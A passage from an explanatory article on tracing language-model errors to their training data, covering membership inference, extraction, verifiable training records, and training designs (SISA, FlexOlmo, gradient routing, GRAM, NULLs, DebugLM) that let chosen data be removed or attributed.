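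Deciding what counts as an unusually low loss is difficult. A model has a low loss on a page it never saw if the page is predictable or if the training data contains close copies of it. If the shop had left one copy of its outdated help page out of the training data, the model would still have had a low loss on that copy because of the other nineteen. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concludes from earlier work that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute that a developer used a specific record, particularly for large models.

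Access to the weights allows other tests. *ImpMIA* (2025) bases one on the weighted sum that Haim and colleagues used. In that sum, an example's coefficient shows whether its gradient helps account for the weights. The test probably works best under conditions similar to theirs, when a network has trained until it fits every example.

Extraction provides stronger evidence, but only for text that the model has memorised. The investigator gives a language model the start of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. In work from 2019 and 2021, cited by Haim and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered sensitive training text by having models complete sentences. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extended extraction to commercial models.

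A long exact match is hard to explain by chance. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row less than once in a quadrillion attempts. But the match doesn't identify which copy of the passage the model learned from. Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, because a document can influence a model without the model memorising it.

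Someone tracing an error can sometimes use extraction to confirm that a false statement was in the training data, but none of these methods can show that a document was absent.

### Verifying a training history

A developer can prove more by keeping suitable records. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, originally to let developers show that they had trained a model themselves. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves the training settings, the sequence of data and a series of full checkpoints. A verifier then checks parts of the run:

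1. Load one of the saved checkpoints.
2. Repeat the recorded updates, with the recorded batches, up to the next checkpoint.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones.
4. Accept that part of the run if the distance is below a threshold.

Hardware limits how strict the threshold can be. Rounding differences accumulate, so two runs gradually diverge even when the developer is honest. Saving checkpoints more often keeps the differences small but takes more storage. Turning off the automatic choice of routines eliminated the differences in Suliman and colleagues' tests, but only when the verifier had the same hardware and software as the developer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead has the developer record extra information that lets a verifier with a different type of processor cancel out the rounding differences.

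A dishonest developer can also exploit the threshold. Suliman and colleagues describe an attack in which the developer claims a learning rate so small that any batch would lead to weights within the permitted distance, though a careful verifier might notice the strange learning rate. *OVIG* (2026) identifies a related weakness in many of these checks, which reduce a whole stretch of training to a single distance between its endpoints.

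In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record short fingerprints at every update instead of saving full checkpoints. One fingerprint covers the batch, another the optimiser state, and a third the weights, which the program first multiplies by a small set of fixed directions. Each record depends on the previous one, so changing an old record would invalidate all the later ones. The weights after one update must have the same fingerprint as the weights before the next, which prevents the developer from quietly altering the model in between.

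The system replays a random 1% or so of the updates during training. Because the replay runs on the developer's own processors, it should avoid most of the differences between types of hardware. A developer who falsifies one update has a 99% chance that it won't be replayed, but one who falsifies 500 has only a 0.7% chance that none will be. The system is therefore much better at detecting a large amount of undeclared data than a single undeclared document.

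For a model with 2 billion weights, Liu and Sharma's system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the training data is open, a verifier can ask whether the run used a particular example and get evidence that it did or didn't. But the checks run on a computer that the developer controls. The fast version uses a disguised program to run them, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate that program.

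Zero-knowledge proofs would remove most of the need for such trust. They let a developer prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data without seeing it.

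The obstacle is the amount of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a method that proves each update in just under a second for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving the first training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about 30 years.

Neither replay nor a proof of this kind can detect an exact forgery. A developer who trained the one-weight model on labels of 1, 1 and 4 could declare labels of 2, 2 and 2, and every rerun would reproduce the checkpoints. The checks show only that the declared data would have produced the weights, not that the developer used it. For a large network, another realistic dataset is very unlikely to produce the same weights at every step, but no one has proved this.

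## Can a model be trained so that the link from data to weights survives?

Training mixes data together in the weights, and even a perfect training log doesn't separate it. Some training methods limit the mixing by confining chosen data to its own part of the model, so a developer can switch that part off and see whether an error goes away. This can work very well, but mostly for sources that someone selected before training. Other methods teach a model to name its sources, but so far this provides little evidence of what caused an answer.

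### Why ordinary training mixes sources

Every training example can change every weight, and each update also depends on the ones before it. In the three-example model, subtracting A's update from the final weight wouldn't give the weight that training without A produces, because the updates from B and C would have been different. Removing A's influence therefore means repeating every update that came after it.

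In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give much the same explanation of why it is hard to remove an example from a trained model, and add that random batches and data order make the problem worse. They regard retraining without the example as the most convincing way to remove it, so they looked for a way to retrain less.

### Separate models for separate data

Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

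1. The developer splits the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within a shard, training starts with one slice of the data and adds the others one at a time, with a checkpoint saved before each addition.
3. The models answer by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the checkpoint from before its slice came in and retrains that one model without the example.

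The other models never used the example, so its influence disappears completely. (Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensemble, built to remove single images, uses a similar design.) According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the deletion guarantee assumes that requests are non-adaptive, meaning that they don't depend on the models' behaviour. This matters for tracing errors because an engineer who deletes examples in response to a wrong answer is making adaptive requests. The paper extends deletion guarantees to them by drawing the shards independently of one another.

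With 20 shards, one deletion affects a twentieth of the system, and slicing saves up to another third of the work on average. The advantage shrinks quickly as deletions land in different shards. Eight random deletions hit about seven of the 20 shards, so sharding alone makes retraining only about three times as fast. Bourtoule and colleagues report that adding 50 slices per shard made retraining 4.63 times as fast for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. The gain disappears beyond about three deletions per shard.

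Each model also learns from far less data, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the shopping records and house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of pictures whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by about 19 points, and the speed-up was only 1.36 times. Starting every model from one pretrained on public data recovers most of the accuracy, but then nobody can delete the public data.

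Testing a suspected training example takes little computation with SISA, but SISA doesn't identify which examples to suspect. If the shop scattered the twenty copies of its outdated page at random over 20 shards, about 13 of the models would learn from at least one copy. Those models would probably outvote the rest, and removing every copy would mean retraining all 13.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides the data by owner instead. It is a mixture-of-experts language model with a public expert, taken from a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens of web text, and seven others. Each data owner trains one expert on their own material, such as news, code or academic papers, next to a frozen copy of the public expert. Because all the experts are trained to work with the same frozen expert, they also work reasonably well with each other when combined. The router needs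 no joint training either. It holds one list of numbers per expert, which starts as an average of embeddings of the owner's documents, and the owner tunes this list along with the expert.

Removing an expert and its router entry therefore removes its dataset from the model without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on unrelated tasks.

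This makes FlexOlmo unusually good for finding which datasets an error depends on. Exact Shapley values normally require training a new model on every subset of the data, but seven removable experts have only 128 combinations, so an engineer could run the same question through all of them.

Removing an expert can leave some of its data's influence behind, for two reasons. First, Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that tunes the router after merging, on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private data. Through that selection, every owner's data affects the whole router, and removing one owner's expert doesn't undo this. The step raises their average benchmark score by about one point, from 51.3 to 52.4. Second, the public expert has to stay, so if a news article ended up in the public data, its influence will remain after the news expert is removed,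 as will any error it caused.

A smaller version of FlexOlmo, with four experts, averaged 47.8 on the benchmarks. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 46.3 when trained on half the data with the same compute, and 51.5 when trained on all the data with twice the compute. Keeping the datasets apart lowers performance, but by less than one might expect.

### Sending updates to chosen weights

Gradient routing trains a single model on all the data but controls which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing an activation a with:

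a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. In the forward pass the two terms add up to a, so the model's output doesn't change. In the backward pass the gradient through a is multiplied by m. With m = 1 the example trains the weights that produce that activation as usual, and with m = 0 it doesn't update them. The developer chooses m for each kind of data and each part of the network.

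We can test what this does and doesn't achieve by adding a second weight to the one-weight model, so that its prediction is (u + v)x. We route A and B to u, and the mislabelled example C to v. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is again 0.5.

| Order of training | u | v | Answer for x = 1 | Answer after deleting v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.75 | 1.625 | 2.375 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B | −0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

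Training without C gives 0.75, so in the first row deleting v removes C's influence exactly. In the second row, deleting v leaves a result far from 0.75. C never updated u, but v was already 2 when training reached A and B, so their updates lowered u to compensate. Restricting which examples can update a weight is not enough if those updates still depend on what the model has learned from other examples.

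Cloud and colleagues used routing to remove a topic from a language model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The topic was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to certain layers.
2. **Route.** Train from scratch on everything. On selected tokens in the forest stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. All other text trains the whole model normally.
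3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with data filtering, which means leaving the forest stories out and training again. When every forest story was labelled, filtering made it hardest to bring the topic back by retraining on 64 forest stories. When some forest stories had no label, routing did better than filtering, both before and after that retraining, because filtering leaves unlabelled stories in the training data and the model learns from them. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and routing more data made it worse still.

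They attribute the result for partly labelled data to what they call absorption. Once the new neurons have specialised in forests, they also activate on unlabelled forest stories and predict much of the text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. For example, when they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of another model's residual stream, tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became closely aligned with that dimension.

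Deleting the chosen neurons can do a lot of general damage. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal looked selective only after some fine-tuning on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, when the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text.

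### Selective gradient masking and GRAM

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in a way that addresses the compensation problem. Their version, selective gradient masking, sets aside some attention heads and neurons for a target subject and treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole model | Only those set aside |
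| Labelled as other material | Set-aside weights switched off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All |

In the two-weight example, A and B would train with v switched off, so u would end at 0.75 in either order. If every example had a correct label, removal would be exact for the same reason. But in the experiments, 75% to 90% of the ordinary text was treated as unlabelled during training, so the rest of the network could still adapt to the set-aside weights.

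The method also masks the gradients of weights rather than those of activations. Masking the gradient of a neuron's activation stops updates to its incoming weights but not to its outgoing weights. The gradient of an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation multiplied by a gradient from later in the network, which the mask doesn't change.

To measure how much still leaks into the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to confine Spanish to the set-aside weights. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the set-aside weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to a leak of roughly 0.7% of the unlabeled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but that range is narrow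 to extrapolate from.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, presumably because some of the biology in medical articles had gone into the set-aside weights. It was also worse at biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but it retained more of the last three subjects than that model did. Reaching the same general performance took 5% to 6% more compute.

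Absorption helps when the goal is removal, but it makes errors harder to trace to particular data. The set-aside weights hold what the model learned from the labelled examples and from some similar data that training also routed there. If an error disappears when those weights are removed, it could have come from either source.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer of the model. They trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, papers and code, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject's modules can be turned on or off separately, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Turning all four subjects on together didn't noticeably hurt performance.

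With full labels, GRAM closely matched models trained separately on filtered data at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. So did small LoRA adapters added to a model trained only on the general data. When only half the data had labels, GRAM removed more of a subject than filtering or LoRA did. Roland and colleagues measured what remained of the subject by the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss on it. That share was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

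In GRAM's 800-million-weight model, each batch of specialist text had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights too. This setting improves performance on the subject but reduces isolation. Switching off the virology module therefore only approximates a model that never trained on the virology papers.

The chosen weights must also have enough capacity to store the data. *LACUNA* (2026), a test of methods for making models forget, planted personal details in a fixed fraction of the weights of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Restricting updates to 5% of the weights worked, although the models memorised less than under normal training. At 1% or 2%, neither model learned the details well enough to be usable.

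### A separate mask for every article

A module for each subject won't help much if the error comes from one page, but a module for each page would make the model impossibly large. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this problem by letting sources share neurons in different combinations. Its models, called NULLs, build on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, which argued that ordinary training inevitably entangles memorised text with general ability.

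Researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP block has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 sinks to switch on for that article. Each sink is therefore switched on for about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only 1.25 sinks per block on average.

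Every article can update the always-active neurons, so updates from other articles interfere with facts that appear in only one. That article's sinks receive much less interference, so they learn those facts first. Once the model predicts the facts well, the gradient fades, and the always-active neurons learn little about them. Information that many articles share still accumulates in the always-active neurons.

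Ghosal and colleagues tested this by switching on the sinks of the most similar other article instead of the article's own. The model lost most facts found only in the original article but kept those that other articles contained or implied. This result closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. The model averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size.

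To trace an answer to an article, one could compare the model's answers with that article's sinks on and off. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this but haven't yet shown that it attributes answers reliably. Something also has to choose the right sinks before the model can use an article's facts. Permanent deletion doesn't scale well. Zeroing one article's sinks removes 1.25% of the pool, so after about 55 deletions half the pool would be gone. Blocking the article's mask avoids this but leaves the weights in place.

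### Teaching a model to name its sources

A developer can train the model to report where information came from, instead of controlling where it goes. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier and inserted it into the text. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They used only half the documents for fine-tuning and tested the model on the other half.

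When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, a good result given how many documents there were to choose from. But repeating the identifier this often required about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document mostly failed, unless the model first recited the rest of the document.

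The identifiers contained parts of people's surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the question. Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname and found that the model's top ten identifiers hardly overlapped. The model still got 39.8% right when the identifiers were random numbers.

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels whole datasets. Each training example appears twice, once normally and once with a debug marker before the question and its dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model gives users ordinary answers and adds a tag when a developer includes the marker. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two models, each with 8 billion weights, on four datasets covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions and unsafe requests. They then used reinforcement learning on a fifth dataset of multiple-choice questions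 about hazardous knowledge.

The table shows how often each method named the right dataset for questions held out of training, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with a billion weights | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Longest matching word sequence in the training answers | 94.4% | 94.2% |

DebugLM performs almost as well as the classifier without a second model. But simple word matching performs almost as well as DebugLM, so these datasets were easy to tell apart.

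Mo and colleagues also converted two of the datasets into two-way multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, while the other methods' accuracy fell sharply. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has learned where its knowledge came from. But the comparison is hardly fair, because DebugLM saw both the question and the answer, while the other methods saw only the answer, and a single letter isn't enough to identify a dataset.

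After fine-tuning with the tags, both models scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The Llama model fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and the Qwen model from 70.1% to 68.7%. The higher scores are from before any of this fine-tuning, so some of the loss may not be due to the tags.

### Does a correct label show causation?

DebugLM's training probably does not preserve the link from data to weights. The test counts a tag as correct if the question comes from the same collection as the training data with that tag. The questions were held out of training, so none of them could have taught the model its answer. A model can score perfectly by recognising the type of question.

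Qwen answered 77.1% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so it must have learned most of those answers earlier. Yet it named the hazardous-knowledge dataset as the source every time.

A test with completely reworded questions is also inconclusive. Both models scored 100%, but all the questions were about the invented authors, the subject of only one of the five datasets.

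Khalifa and colleagues have a somewhat better case because each of their facts appeared in only one document, so a correct citation identifies the only place the model could have learned the fact. But the model could still learn the fact and the document's identifier as two separate associations, and it could give a wrong answer while confidently citing a document that didn't contribute to that answer.

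A more informative experiment would use two datasets that cover the same topic but disagree. Suppose the shop tagged its old and new help pages separately, and the chatbot answers a question about returns with "14 days". If it names the old pages as its source, the topic alone can't explain the choice, because both sets cover returns. The shop could then retrain the chatbot without the old pages and see whether the answer changed to 30 days. Mo and colleagues did neither test.

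DebugLM can also refuse questions associated with a chosen tag, and did so almost perfectly in experiments. This may be useful in an emergency, but what the model learned from the dataset remains in its weights.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Smallest unit | Does removal match training without the data? | Cost in capability | What someone must fix before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
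| SISA | One example | Exactly, for non-adaptive requests | Under 2 points on easy tasks, about 19 on ImageNet | Random shards |
| FlexOlmo | One dataset | Exactly, without router tuning | About 4 points behind unrestricted training with twice the compute | One expert per dataset |
| Selective gradient masking | One subject | Approximately | 5–6% more compute | The subject and some labels |
| GRAM | One subject | Approximately | Small | The subjects and some labels |
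| NULLs | One article | Closely, in tests | None found on four benchmarks | The boundaries of every source |
| Source-aware training | One document | Removes nothing | Worse prediction of ordinary text | Document identifiers |
| DebugLM | One dataset or part of one | Removes nothing | 1 to 6 points on MMLU | Dataset tags |

The last column shows the biggest limitation for anyone tracing an error. Developers can plan for virology, or for a publisher who might withdraw its articles, but no one at OpenAI would have planned a separate module for goblins. This limits SISA least because it treats all examples alike, but SISA needs another method to find the example that caused the error. A gradient log such as Traceprop's also requires no guess about future errors, but it gives only estimates, whereas SISA and FlexOlmo can remove data exactly.

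It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the large amount of training that an assistant goes through after these designs sort the data. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would reinforce or erode it, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs.

FlexOlmo's guarantee covers only the files each owner trained on, so it doesn't cover influence that passes through model outputs. If one owner trained on text written by a model that had learned from a second owner's data, removing the second owner's expert would leave some of that data's influence in the first owner's expert. The subliminal learning experiments suggest that inspecting the first owner's files might not reveal this influence.
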